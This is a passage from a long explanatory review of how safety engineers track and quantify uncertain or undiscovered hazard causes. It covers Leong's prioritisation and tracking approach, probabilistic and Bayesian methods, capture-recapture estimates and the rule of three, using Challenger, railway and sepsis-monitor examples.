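A long record is not much use if nobody has time to work through it, so in his thesis Leong expands the procedure into what he calls the Target-Analysis-Goal approach. Analysts identify an uncertain cause (the target), document and prioritise it (the analysis), and plan how to track and address it (the goal). The approach works best for risks that the team can tolerate in the meantime. These usually include doubts about a design at the concept stage, when there is time to return to them, but may not include doubts that come up during a flight trial.

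Priority depends on criticality and expected effort. For criticality, the team considers how likely the suspected cause is to lead to harm and how serious the harm would be, then chooses a score from 0 to 1. Effort is the average of three scores on the same scale:

expected effort = (complexity + novelty + resource scarcity) / 3

Complexity covers matters such as how many parts and tasks depend on one another. Novelty is high when little earlier experience applies. Leong's own name for the last score is "resource availability", but he reverses the scale so that 1 means that people, skills or time are scarce. He gives three examples, taken from different cases:

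| Uncertainty | Complexity | Novelty | Resource scarcity | Expected effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the people assessing safety have enough expertise | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| How the space shuttle Challenger's seals perform in the cold | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Whether subcontractors modifying an aircraft comply with standards | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The team then plots criticality against effort on a four-quadrant chart. One strategy Leong suggests is to start with uncertainties that are critical and easy to investigate, give extra resources to those that are critical and difficult, and leave the rest until people are free. He warns that avoiding an uncertainty because it would take a lot of work is dangerous.

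Leong's railway example shows how the ordering could still go wrong. In 2011, two trains collided on China's Yongwen line after an error in the track signalling system, killing 40 people. Leong applied his approach to an existing STPA of the railway as if the accident had not yet happened, using fictional answers to the scoring questions. Fatigue among maintenance workers scored 0.7 for criticality and 0.2 for effort. The software's behaviour when a signal is abnormal scored 0.9 for criticality and 0.7 for effort. Under the suggested strategy, the team would start with fatigue, although Leong thinks it was the software's behaviour that could plausibly have led to the signalling error. A well-staffed team could investigate both at once, but a small one might never get to the software.

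The average can also hide an obstacle. If a question is simple and familiar but nobody is available to look into it, the scores of 0, 0 and 1 give an expected effort of 0.33, which looks easy. Criticality is even harder to score, because the team has to estimate it without the knowledge they are trying to obtain. Leong accepts that the real risk may be higher than the estimate and that two analysts may disagree. He suspects that averaging their scores would mislead, and suggests that they discuss their differences instead. The scores work best as a rough ranking, with the reasons written beside them.

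### From a suspicion to a plan

Leong wants a four-part plan for each uncertainty that the team decides to pursue. The team identifies what could detect a change, decides who will collect the information and when, sets trigger points at which somebody must make a decision, and prepares possible responses. A trigger can be a date, such as a quarterly review, or an event, such as a measurement that passes a limit.

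Leong illustrates the plan with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings failed to seal the joints in the solid rocket boosters in the cold, and hot gas escaped. He draws on sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the accident to explain that analysts had data on the O-rings from warmer launches but too little to judge how they would behave at low temperatures.

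Under his plan, people with the experience to find the right documents would have gathered design and flight data on the O-rings and reported regularly to a safety committee. Evidence of a plausible hazard would have prompted the committee to weigh the risk against the need for more information and decide what to change.

This would have assigned necessary work, but missing data was only part of the problem. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that managers had placed a launch constraint on the joint in 1985 and then waived it for one flight after another. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against going ahead. NASA therefore already had something like a trigger and people willing to raise the alarm, but it had nobody who would hold the launch until the question was answered. Leong does not say whether the committee in his example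 could have done so.

### How an entry changes and when it can close

Some uncertainties shrink as test results come in and suppliers settle their specifications. Leong points out that this increases confidence in the assessment but does not in itself make the system safer, since the new information may confirm the danger.

Answering one question can also raise another. In one of his examples, a flight trial establishes that an aircraft can fly a planned profile. The team then learns that an experienced pilot flew it, and nobody knows whether a junior pilot could do the same. Tracking may also reveal something nobody had thought of, which then needs its own risk assessment.

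When a trigger point arrives, the team reassesses the risk and its confidence in that assessment. If the risk is unacceptable, the team can change the system or the way people use it. If the information is still too weak, the team keeps tracking. On the railway, for example, a preliminary document might describe how software handles abnormal signals. Leong would keep the entry open until the final document confirmed that the programmers had implemented this handling.

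The team may stop tracking an uncertain cause when the uncertainty is resolved, or when it is confident that the risk is acceptable despite what it still does not know. The second condition needs more scrutiny, because a team short of time can always declare itself confident. If the team's findings overturn an assumption in an earlier safety assessment, Leong wants the analysts to review that assessment and keep tracking the cause while they do so.

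### An entry for the slipped sensor

The entry below applies Leong's questions to the sepsis system. The details are invented, and the rows for interim risk and the final deadline are additions to his guide.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suspected cause | A sensor slips off during a feed and the monitor stores false oxygen readings. These hide the signs of sepsis from the model, so no alarm sounds. |
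| Place in STPA | Loss scenario for "the physician does not order a blood culture while the infant has late-onset sepsis" |
| Origin | A nurse's remark to a developer on 3 March |
| Known | Sensors slip during some feeds, and the monitor stores the readings. |
| Not known | How often this happens, and whether it can suppress an alarm |
| Criticality | 0.8. A missed infection could kill an infant. The likelihood is a guess. |
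| Expected effort | 0.4 (complexity 0.4, novelty 0.5, resource scarcity 0.3) |
| Interim risk | Tolerable in shadow mode, because physicians do not use the predictions |
| Monitoring | Nurses log feeds and slips for eight weeks. Developers match the log to the monitor's readings, then add similar false readings to the stored records of infants who had sepsis and run the model again. |
| People responsible | Senior nurse for the log, lead developer for the reruns, ward safety lead for the decision |
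| Event trigger | Any infection that the model caught in the original records but misses in a rerun |
| Date triggers | Review at four weeks. Decision at eight weeks, even if the log is incomplete. |
| Planned response | Display "no reliable oxygen reading", ask staff to check the sensor, and test the change |
| Final deadline | Before the system leaves shadow mode |
| Condition for closing | The reruns lose no alarms, or tests show that the change works. The safety lead signs the reasons. |

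The record needs a separate entry for whether a silent alarm would reassure physicians, with a plan to observe them using the system in a simulation. The eight-week study could also raise a new question. For example, if only day-shift nurses kept the log, the developers would still not know how often sensors slip at night.

### Other ways of tracking doubt

Leading indicators offer a similar kind of monitoring. Leveson's *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program* starts from assumptions about why accidents occur. In a presentation on aviation safety, Thomas and Malmquist (2018) describe a four-step version. Analysts identify vulnerabilities, using STPA for future problems and a companion method, CAST, for past accidents. They then identify the existing controls and assumptions, develop indicators, and plan what to do in future. On the ward, the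 developers might assume that sensors stay attached and count implausible readings each day as possible signs of detached sensors.

Unlike an uncertainty, an assumption commits the team to a provisional answer. Leong cites standards that treat an assumption as a claim made without supporting evidence, and he worries that it can hide uncertainties. In his example, a team assumes that a new system will operate only in conditions it has met in trials, but the team is uncertain how long the system will run each day and how many people it will take to operate. If the team writes down only the assumption, it may not notice that longer days or a larger crew have made the trial results out of date. Leong therefore wants teams to track an assumption and its uncertainties together.

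Indicators do have one advantage over the record, which contains only what somebody doubted. They can show that an assumption was wrong even if everyone believed it.

Engineers can also record doubts in a safety case. Some write a separate confidence argument, which explains why the evidence deserves trust and where it falls short. Leong and colleagues mention that this argument could include epistemic uncertainty but leave that to future work. Other engineers list "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false. The slipped sensor would be a defeater for the claim that the system warns physicians when an infant deteriorates. Recording it in the safety case shows which claim it could undermine, which a separate list might not show. However, engineers can't add a doubt to the argument until someone has written the claim it threatens. Leong and colleagues observe that teams often write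 safety cases near the end of development, when the design is hard to change, and want them to start much earlier.

Some safety cases attach safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, to particular claims. If a measurement crosses its limit, the claim is in doubt. The number of sepsis alarms a day could be one such indicator, with the developers' maximum of three as its limit. It would show staff that there were too many false alarms, but it would not reveal an infection hidden by a slipped sensor, because that infection triggers no alarm. Staff would need another measurement, such as the share of confirmed infections that the system missed, and even that would not show why the system missed them.

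A team can combine these methods. If the developers close the sensor entry after eight weeks, they could keep the rate of slips as an indicator in case a new type of sensor or a change in feeding practice makes the problem worse.

### When deferral becomes neglect

Leong and colleagues want analysts to defer judgement on uncertain causes instead of discarding them. The main danger of deferring is that a team approves a system while the hardest questions about it are recorded but unanswered.

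The 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which by Leong's figures killed 165 of the 226 people on board, shows how this can happen. An earlier safety audit had raised concerns about the platform's design and concluded that its fire-fighting system needed deeper analysis. Because of cost and risk, nobody prioritized that analysis or followed it up, and the system's failure contributed to the disaster. Leong uses this to argue for tracking uncertainty, but it is also a warning about his own approach. The auditors had identified the concern and other people then ranked it too low, which could also happen in a record with priority scores.

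Leong's safeguards are named owners, regular reports and trigger points. In the railway plan, software engineers report to a monthly safety forum and go directly to the safety committee if they find a problem. If they have no data after two months and the uncertainty could still be critical, the committee has to decide on a different plan. This deadline is probably the most valuable safeguard, because the other triggers depend on somebody finding something. Without it, an entry could stay open indefinitely if the engineers were too busy to look. Leong's general guide offers periodic triggers as one option, but requiring a date for every critical entry would be safer.

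The date also has to come before the design becomes hard to change. Leong describes a military system that engineers build around the navy's message format before anyone decides it must also work with the air force. If a message that means "friendly" in one format means "hostile" in the other, the forces could fire on their own side. A reminder to check compatibility would be much more useful before manufacture than after.

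Owners need access to the information required to resolve a question, as well as responsibility for it. In 1995, the UK Ministry of Defence ordered eight Chinook helicopters from Boeing without buying the software source code it needed to assess their safety. Making one of the ministry's analysts responsible for the question would not have given them the code. Boeing could have supplied it, but the ministry needed to raise the question before the contract was signed.

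Leong interviewed practitioners about his approach and acknowledges that it takes extra time and staff. His plans for Challenger and the railway are reconstructions, so we cannot tell from them whether a team under pressure would keep to a two-month deadline. For the sepsis system, the strongest safeguard is probably the rule that it cannot leave shadow mode while the entry is open, because neglecting the question would then delay the people who want to use the system.

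## Putting numbers on uncertain and undiscovered causes

The criticality score of 0.8 for the slipped sensor depends on a guessed likelihood. *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems* (Bjerga, Aven and Zio, 2016) examines how STAMP (with its method STPA) and FRAM treat uncertainty and potential surprises. It concludes that both may reduce surprises by helping analysts understand the system and its risks better, but that people making decisions about risk need other approaches as well. One reason, given in *Structural causal modeling and STPA for the risk analysis* (Riccardi, Compare and colleagues, 2025), which deals with hydrogen-powered trains, is that it is hard to decide which risks to tackle first without probabilities.

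Leveson thinks probabilities would be worthless or misleading for most of the causes STPA finds, although assigning one to each cause is the obvious way to supplement the analysis.

### Leveson's case against probabilities

One of Leveson's objections in *Engineering a Safer World*, her book on STAMP, is that analysts multiply small probabilities as if the events were independent. At Bhopal, the Indian pesticide plant where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of operation at once. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being out of service (an invented figure), multiplying would give a one-in-10,000 chance of all four being out together. Leveson argues that the outages were not a coincidence, because the engineering and management decisions behind them had common origins.

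Leveson also objects that the calculations usually leave out design errors. One Air Force system had a relief valve to prevent excess pressure and a backup valve. The operator commanded the first valve to open, and the indicator lights came on. But the engineers had wired the lights to detect power at the valve, and the valve had stayed shut. The operator saw no need for the backup, and there was an explosion. Analysts had correctly calculated that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but they had not considered the wiring. She says that nobody could have quantified that error, and that anyone who had found it should have corrected it instead of giving it a probability.

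She takes the same view of software, complex human decisions and weaknesses in management. Analysts do not know how to obtain a "failure" probability for these causes, so they leave them out or use a number "pulled out of the air for convenience". Past data are little help when the new system is designed or used differently.

*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) applies this argument to the risk matrix, a grid in which engineers rate each event by severity and likelihood. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated several losses of communication as relatively unlikely, although one such loss had contributed to a friendly-fire accident in 1994. In another case, a naval vessel entered service based on its official assessment and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. The accident resembled a scenario from an STPA that the project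 had ignored.

Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from projects her own group analysed. It is fairly good evidence that the official assessments omitted important scenarios, but weaker evidence that nobody could have estimated how likely those scenarios were, because one collision is not enough to tell whether a probability estimate was wrong.

She proposes replacing likelihood with the strength of the controls that engineers could apply, which she ranks from strongest to weakest:

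1. The design can eliminate the cause, with high assurance.
2. The design can make the cause rarer or keep it under control.
3. The design or the operating procedures can detect the cause and limit its effects.
4. Only training and procedures are available.

A message that the oxygen reading is unreliable would put the slipped sensor in the third rank. Ignored alarms would be in the fourth if the hospital could do nothing about them except train physicians. Developers can make these judgements before the design is finished, when they have no failure rates to consult. Leveson accepts that the scheme assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely, but this seems safer than most assumptions.

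She does not object to all numbers. For a NASA study of crewed space missions, her group combined ratings of each hazard's severity and of how well engineers could mitigate it into a weighted score. But such ratings describe what a team could do about a cause, not whether the cause is real. Her advice to fix a flaw instead of measuring it suits the miswired lights, where the flaw was certain and the repair cheap. It is less useful when a flaw is only suspected, because there may be nothing to fix, and some remedies, such as a lower alarm threshold, cause harm themselves. The developers then need to judge how likely the suspicion is to be right, even if they never put a number on it.

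### What a single probability can hide

Suppose the developers think there is a 0.2 chance that a slipped sensor can hide an infection from the model at all. If it can, they think there is a 0.1 chance that this will harm an infant during the system's first year on the ward. The overall chance of harm is the product:

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

Now suppose that the laboratory processes blood cultures more slowly at night. Years of hospital records leave no doubt that this delays treatment, and they give a 0.02 chance of harm over a year. (All these figures are invented.) A risk matrix would put both problems in the same row, but they call for different responses. The sensor problem probably does not exist, so the developers should find out whether it does. The hospital needs no further study to confirm the night-time delay, but it has to decide whether to pay for more laboratory staff or accept the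 risk.

The difference becomes larger if 50 similar hospitals have the same problem. For both the laboratory delay and the sensor, the expected number of hospitals where an infant is harmed is one. With the laboratory delay, there is about a 36% chance of no harm at any hospital, assuming that harm at one doesn't affect the chance of harm at another. With the sensor, that chance is about 80%, but if the link is real, it is real at every hospital, and the expected number with harm is five. Uncertainty about whether a cause exists doesn't average out across hospitals as chance variation does.

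A test can change the 0.2. Suppose the planned reruns with false readings would reveal a real link 80% of the time and would wrongly suggest one 5% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the link exists is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05

The numerator is the chance that the link exists and the test misses it. The denominator adds to this the chance that there is no link and the test finds nothing.

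| Stage | Chance that the link exists | Chance of harm in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Test finds nothing | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Test indicates a link | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The calculation depends on the 80% estimate being accurate. If the nurses' log covered only day shifts, and slips at night last longer, the test might reveal a real link just 40% of the time. A negative result would then lower the 0.2 only to about 0.14. A reader who saw only the final 0.05 could not tell that it depended on the log.

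The managers therefore need to know the chance that the link exists, the chance of harm if it does, and how well supported both numbers are. Risk researchers call this support the strength of knowledge. In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues write a probability as P(A | K), where A is the event and K is the background knowledge behind the estimate. Two teams can give the same probability even if one has plentiful data, reliable models and experts who agree, while the other has little besides strong assumptions. Flage and colleagues want analysts to report K along with the probability.

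Some statisticians reply that probability needs no supplement, because it already expresses a person's degree of belief and the only difficulty is measuring that belief well. Flage and colleagues accept that this is defensible when the person who assesses the risk also makes the decision. But analysts usually assess risks for somebody else. The sepsis developers would know how rough their 0.2 was, but the hospital's managers would not unless the developers told them.

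### Turning an STPA into a Bayesian network

A team with dozens of loss scenarios cannot easily multiply the probabilities by hand, so several researchers have converted STPA results into Bayesian networks. Each node in the network is a variable, such as "sensor has slipped", and each arrow shows that the probability of one variable depends on another. When someone enters an observation, software recalculates the other probabilities.

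*Risk analysis methodology using STPA-based Bayesian network* (Basnet, BahooToroody and colleagues, 2023) does this for remote pilotage, in which a pilot guides a ship without boarding it. The method starts with an ordinary STPA, then identifies accidents and incidents as a stage between hazards and losses, names the controlled process in each unsafe control action, and groups scenarios that share a cause. Each group can then become one node, so a cause that contributes to several unsafe control actions appears only once, whereas the fault-tree logic described earlier would need a separate event for it in each place. The finished network links a single fault to hazards, accidents and losses, and is meant to help pilots judge the danger when something goes wrong during an operation.

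The main obstacle is how many numbers are needed. Each node needs a table with an entry for every combination of its own states and those of its direct causes. With ten yes-or-no causes, a yes-or-no node's table has 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, entries. Basnet and colleagues report that an earlier railway study limited each node to three direct causes for this reason. They reduced the number of entries with a "noisy-OR" gate, which needs only one probability per cause, on the assumption that each cause produces the effect independently.

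Suppose that a slipped sensor alone leads to a late blood culture with probability 0.1, and a physician's habit of ignoring alarms does so with probability 0.3. If both are present, the gate gives

1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.37

This treats the causes as if they acted separately, but a physician cannot ignore an alarm that never sounded because a sensor slipped. An analyst would have to notice this dependence and use a full table instead. Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, and an STPA control structure is full of them. To show how false alarms gradually reduce a physician's trust, the team would have to repeat the same variables for each time period.

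Noisy-OR gates can include a "leak", the probability that the effect occurs when all the identified causes are absent. With a leak of 0.02, the chance of a late culture is 0.02 when the sensor is in place and the physician takes every alarm seriously, and 0.38 when both causes are present. The leak gives undiscovered causes a place in the model, but someone has to choose its value without knowing what those causes are.

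The other probabilities need a source too. Basnet and colleagues note that earlier networks for autonomous ships could combine expert judgement with data. Downes (2013), in *An investigation into hazard-centric analysis of complex autonomous systems*, started from HAZOP instead of STPA. He adjusted a network of the causes and effects that a HAZOP team expected, using results from Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a model many times with randomly varied conditions. This is a reasonable way to get numbers when a system is too new to have a history, but a simulation can only produce behaviour that its model allows. For example, it would not reveal that sensors slip during feeds unless someone had included that possibility.

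Leveson's objection therefore still applies to many of the inputs. Because a network calculates consistently from a guess, developers can use it to find out whether the guess matters. If changing the chance of a slip from 0.01 to 0.1 barely affects the result, they can investigate something else. But they should not treat the result as a measured risk. The doubt about whether the link exists should also have its own node, with a probability of 0.2 in this example. Otherwise the arrow from the sensor to the missed infection would look as well established as the others.

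An ordinary Bayesian network also may not predict what will happen if the team changes something, because its arrows need not represent causes. Suppose slipped sensors and late diagnoses are both more common on busy nights. Ward records would show them occurring together even if neither caused the other, and in that case better sensors would not lead to earlier diagnoses. Riccardi and colleagues use structural causal models, whose arrows must represent causes, so analysts can calculate the effect of an intervention. In their small example, poor operating conditions affect both an operator's ability to complete an emergency procedure and the reliability of the safety device it activates. They use STPA to find a hazard and the causal model to explore how severe the consequences might be in different conditions. The causal model can expose a misleading correlation if analysts have included the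 shared cause, such as the busy nights in the ward example.

### Intervals and belief masses

If a single number looks too exact, analysts can give a range. Suppose the sepsis developers agree that a real link would have a 0.1 chance of causing harm, but their estimates of the chance that the link exists run from 0.05 to 0.6. The chance of harm is then between 0.005 and 0.06. A manager can see how far the team disagrees, since the highest estimate is twelve times the lowest. Settling whether the link exists would replace the range with either zero or 0.1.

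Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, lets an analyst leave some belief uncommitted. The analyst might assign 0.1 to "the link exists", 0.5 to "it does not" and the remaining 0.4 to "I cannot tell". The support for the link is then at least 0.1 and at most 0.5. With an ordinary probability, the analyst would have to divide the 0.4 between yes and no, and nobody could later see how much of the answer was ignorance. Basnet and colleagues describe researchers who used evidence theory to improve the starting probabilities in an STPA-based network for airdrops of heavy equipment.

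The theory also has rules for combining the opinions of several experts, but the standard rule can give badly wrong results when the experts disagree. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that a missed alarm came from a slipped sensor and gives 1% to a damaged cable. Another is 99% sure that the threshold was too high and also gives 1% to the cable. The standard rule discards the conflicting opinions and assigns 100% to the cable, because it is the only cause both experts considered possible. Researchers have devised other rules to avoid this, so the result can depend on which rule the analyst chooses.

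Flage and colleagues report that risk analysts have not broadly accepted these methods. A main objection is that the numbers lack a clear practical meaning, whereas a person can at least interpret a probability of 0.3 as a fair price for a bet. They add that experts may find it no easier to agree on two limits than on one value. For the sepsis team, a range with a sentence explaining the disagreement would probably be enough, because more elaborate mathematics is harder to justify when its inputs are the same few opinions.

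### Estimating what nobody has found

Probabilities and ranges apply to causes that somebody has already named. To estimate how many causes are still undiscovered, some researchers have borrowed a technique from biologists, who tag and release some animals, then check how many of the next catch have tags. If most do, the population is probably small.

Suppose two teams analyse the sepsis system separately. One finds 40 causes and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The first team has found 20 of the second team's 30, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the causes there are, its 40 imply a total of 60:

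40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 50 different causes, so the estimate implies that 10 remain undiscovered. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, explain that this formula assumes the teams work independently and that every item is equally easy to find. They compared six versions using simulated software inspections, and Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples, was best for deciding whether to inspect again. It gives 59.5 here instead of 60, so the correction hardly matters. If the teams had found five and four causes, with only one in common, the correction would reduce the estimate from 20 to 14.

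Neither assumption is very realistic for hazard analysis. Suppose both teams use a shared catalogue of causes such as HOT-PIE. They still find 40 and 30 causes, but the overlap rises to 25 because the catalogue leads them to the same entries. The estimate becomes 40 × 30 / 25 = 48. The teams have found 45 different causes between them, so only three appear to be missing, even though the combined list is five causes shorter than before and the system is no safer.

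Differences in how hard causes are to find can be just as misleading. A system might have 30 obvious causes and 30 obscure ones. Each of two teams finds all the obvious causes and three obscure ones that the other misses. Both lists have 33 entries, 30 of them shared, so the estimate is about 36. The teams have found 36 between them and appear to have finished, but 24 causes remain. A cause that neither team could have thought of, such as the hire cars that stopped the ferries, has no effect on the estimate.

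The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of nurses and the other of software engineers, they may find 40 and 30 causes with only five in common, which gives an estimate of 240 causes in total. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* describes extreme overestimates and underestimates as a known weakness of the technique in software inspection.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried it on a real project. Two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a vehicle, and each kept its own list of hazards. Independent safety auditors compared the lists twice:

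| Stage of the assessment | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | In common | Found in all | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end, the estimated number of undiscovered hazards was about one. Caseley and colleagues suggest that hazard identification had matured, which is plausible, as both contractors had spent longer on the work. However, both used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects under the same safety standard, so they could easily have missed the same hazards. A different auditor made the second comparison, and matching the entries took judgement. One contractor had listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications where the other had written "human error". An auditor who counts those as a match will estimate fewer missing hazards than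 one who does not.

The comparison was useful whatever the true total, because it showed that one contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation. The ministry told the winner about some of its possible omissions. For a sepsis team, the entries that appear on only one list are probably more useful than the estimate. If the team wants an estimate, the two groups should search separately before either opens the catalogue, then count what the catalogue adds. A low estimate is poor evidence that they can stop looking, but a high one is a reason to continue unless the groups were chosen to look at different things.

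### What a run without failures can show

Teams can also learn about undiscovered causes by running the system and counting failures, without having to know what would cause them. If *n* trials produce no failure, a simple upper limit for the chance of failure in each trial is 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written with surgeons in mind, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It comes from asking how high the failure rate *p* could be before *n* successes in a row became a one-in-twenty event:

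(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

Suppose the developers take the records of 150 infants whose infections the model caught, add false oxygen readings to each, and find that no alarm disappears. The limit is 3/150, or 2%. They could also calculate a Bayesian estimate of the kind that *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes. If they start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average estimate after 150 successes is 1/152, or about 0.7%. This is lower than the limit because it is a central estimate.

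Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the chance of failure stays the same. Ten reruns of one infant's record with slightly different false readings are much alike, so they aren't ten independent trials. If the developers reran all 150 records this way, they would have 1,500 results and could claim a limit of 0.2%, but the evidence would be closer to 150 trials than to 1,500. The trials also have to resemble actual use. Data from day shifts don't establish a limit for night shifts, and a new type of sensor could make all the old results irrelevant.

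*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares the usual calculation, which assumes that tests are independent, with a cautious one that allows for doubt about independence. The two give similar confidence in the software at first. As successes accumulate, the cautious figure rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. This is probably because an assessor would also see a very long run of successes if the tests kept repeating each other and never reached the conditions in which the software fails.

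Even with perfect trials, the limit falls slowly. To support the battery maker's figure of one venting in 10 million flight hours, testers would need 30 million hours without a venting, which is more than 3,400 years for a single battery. Nobody could do that before release. For loss of control over an AI system, it is also unclear what would count as a trial.

The rule is more useful for fairly common failures, where it can cover causes that a list would leave out. If the ward counts every infection the system misses, the limit includes misses from slipped sensors, loose cables and causes nobody has named, as long as they can occur during the trial and somebody would notice the result. Some of the most important causes can't occur in shadow mode, because physicians can't grow tired of the alarms or feel reassured when none sounds.

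## Tests of whether these methods find causes that others miss

Counting failures on the ward can show how often the sepsis system misses an infection, but not whether a catalogue of prompts would have helped its developers discover why. Researchers can test that by applying another method to a previously analysed system and seeing what it adds. The easiest result to get is a longer list of causes, but it is harder to show that the extra causes are real, and harder still to show that analysts would have found them before an accident.

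### Eight additions to published analyses

Leong tried his approach on two published examples. One was an STPA of China's Yongwen railway by Song and colleagues, written after the 2011 collision. The other was the wheel brake of a fictitious aircraft in the standard ARP 4761, which includes a fault tree and an FMEA of the brake. He took pairs of items from each analysis, searched the HOT-PIE headings that fitted them and turned a relevant prompt into questions. For example, the railway diagram showed workers maintaining the equipment at the train control centre. Leong found "fatigue" and "performance slip" under "human" and chose fatigue. He asked, among other things, whether the workers rested enough before a repair and whether there were criteria for stopping work in bad weather.

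| Original analysis | Cause that Leong added | HOT-PIE heading | His classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, STPA | Fatigue among the workers who maintain the control centre's equipment | Human | Known |
| Railway, STPA | Insufficient or late technical support from the Shanghai Railway Bureau | Organisation | Unknown |
| Railway, STPA | Software that cannot handle an abnormal signal | Technology | Known |
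| Railway, STPA | Too little human oversight when a signal is abnormal | Process | Unknown |
| Wheel brake, fault tree | A pilot who reacts slowly because of a limited view | Human | Known |
| Wheel brake, fault tree | A logic error in messages to or from the brake computer | Information | Known |
| Wheel brake, FMEA | A mechanical fault at the control valves | Technology | Known |
| Wheel brake, FMEA | A pilot who is overloaded in an emergency and brakes by mistake | Process | Unknown |

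In these trials, Leong calls an uncertainty "known" if the original analysis had already connected the two items, and "unknown" if it had not. Song and colleagues had connected the maintenance workers to the equipment, so fatigue counts as known even though their analysis did not mention it. If "known" means that the team has already raised the question, all eight uncertainties were probably unknown before Leong opened the catalogue.

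The software cause is the most important of the eight. In the published STPA, a component failure gave the control centre's computer false information about which track was occupied, so the signal for that section was wrong. Leong asked whether the software could handle such an abnormality and fail safely. He thinks this question could plausibly have led analysts to the signalling error behind the collision. He does not claim the same for the other three railway causes.

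That is reasonable, but one of the flaws Song and colleagues had already listed was that the equipment's design could not keep its data correct and up to date after a lightning strike and a component failure. Anyone who followed up that flaw would probably have asked about the software before long. The catalogue therefore led to a more specific question about a problem already on their list. Leong accepts that ordinary STPA might have identified all four railway causes, though he argues it would have done so less systematically.

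The wheel-brake additions raise similar doubts. The FMEA attributed the loss of a command from the brake computer to electrical faults, and Leong added a sticking valve as another possible cause. But the standard's fault tree has a branch for the loss of hydraulic components, where a sticking valve would probably belong. Two of the other additions concern the pilot. Leong notes that a fault tree for a component does not normally cover human error, which may be left to a separate human-factors analysis. A real aircraft project might therefore have recorded both pilot causes elsewhere. The example in ARP 4761 is also meant to show engineers how the procedure works, so its omissions are not surprising.

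An STPA of the brake would have been a harder test for the catalogue. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes an earlier case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to the same wheel brake. Leveson's team found hazards that the standard's process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Three of Leong's four additions to the brake analyses are about software or pilots. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from looking beyond the components, which analysts using STPA do without a catalogue.

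### What setting hindsight aside can repair

Leong carried out the railway trial as if he did not know what had caused the collision, and compared his results with the facts only afterwards. This is much better than working backwards from the known cause. He also recorded his steps, so a reader can follow them from the false track information to the "technology" heading, then to "software issue", and then to the question about abnormal signals. Three of his four causes have no clear link to the accident, which suggests that he was not simply looking for the known cause.

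But Leong could not forget the accident. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, even when they try to ignore it. The catalogue had so many prompts that Leong had to choose which ones to pursue. He scored the software as the most critical of the four causes and chose it for his worked action plan. An analyst in 2010 might have made the same choice, or might have focused on fatigue instead.

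The material Leong started from was a bigger problem, because it contained hindsight that he could not have removed however disciplined he was. In their STPA, Song and colleagues name the two trains that collided and the section of track where they collided. They list as an unsafe control action that the control centre did not receive the information that the front train was occupying that section. Leong based his software question on two other entries from the same analysis, the false track information and the wrong signal. An analyst in 2010 would have had a description of the signalling system, but not a list of failures that matched the following year's accident.

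The evidence has weaknesses besides hindsight. Leong developed the approach, chose the examples, applied the approach himself and judged whether the results were useful. No second analyst spent the same extra time rereading the published STPA without the catalogue. People who go over a colleague's work for another day usually find something, so the four extra causes do not show how much the catalogue contributed.

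He also did not count the prompts that led nowhere or estimate how much work it would take to investigate the causes he found. Suppose each suspicion takes two days to check and one in 20 turns out to be real (both figures are invented). The team would then spend an average of 40 working days for each real cause. That could be worthwhile for a national railway and too much for a small hospital project, but neither can decide without real figures.

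The trials also don't establish whether the extra causes are right. Leong did not find out whether the maintenance workers were tired or whether the railway bureau's support was late. He could not have verified the causes for the wheel brake, because the aircraft does not exist.

### What seven practitioners thought

Leong also interviewed seven people who worked on safety for the Singapore air force or the country's defence agency. Two had five to ten years' experience in safety, three had ten to fifteen, and two had more than fifteen. He explained the railway accident and the published STPA, showed them how he had applied his approach to it, and asked them to rate statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Most interviews lasted one and a half to two hours.

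| Statement | Response |
|---|---|
| Almost all the information needed is available at the time of the analysis | Most disagreed |
| Epistemic uncertainty has significantly affected my trust in the results | Mean 3.7 |
| Existing assessments manage this uncertainty well | Mean 2.4 |
| The catalogue can add to existing assessments | Most strongly agreed |
| The catalogue will help me identify uncertainties that I could easily overlook | Most strongly agreed |
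| The catalogue is worth the effort | Mean 3.0 |
| It is important to prioritise the uncertainties | Most strongly agreed |
| The scoring factors help me focus on the more important ones | Mean 4.1 |
| Prioritising is worth the effort | Mean 4.1 |
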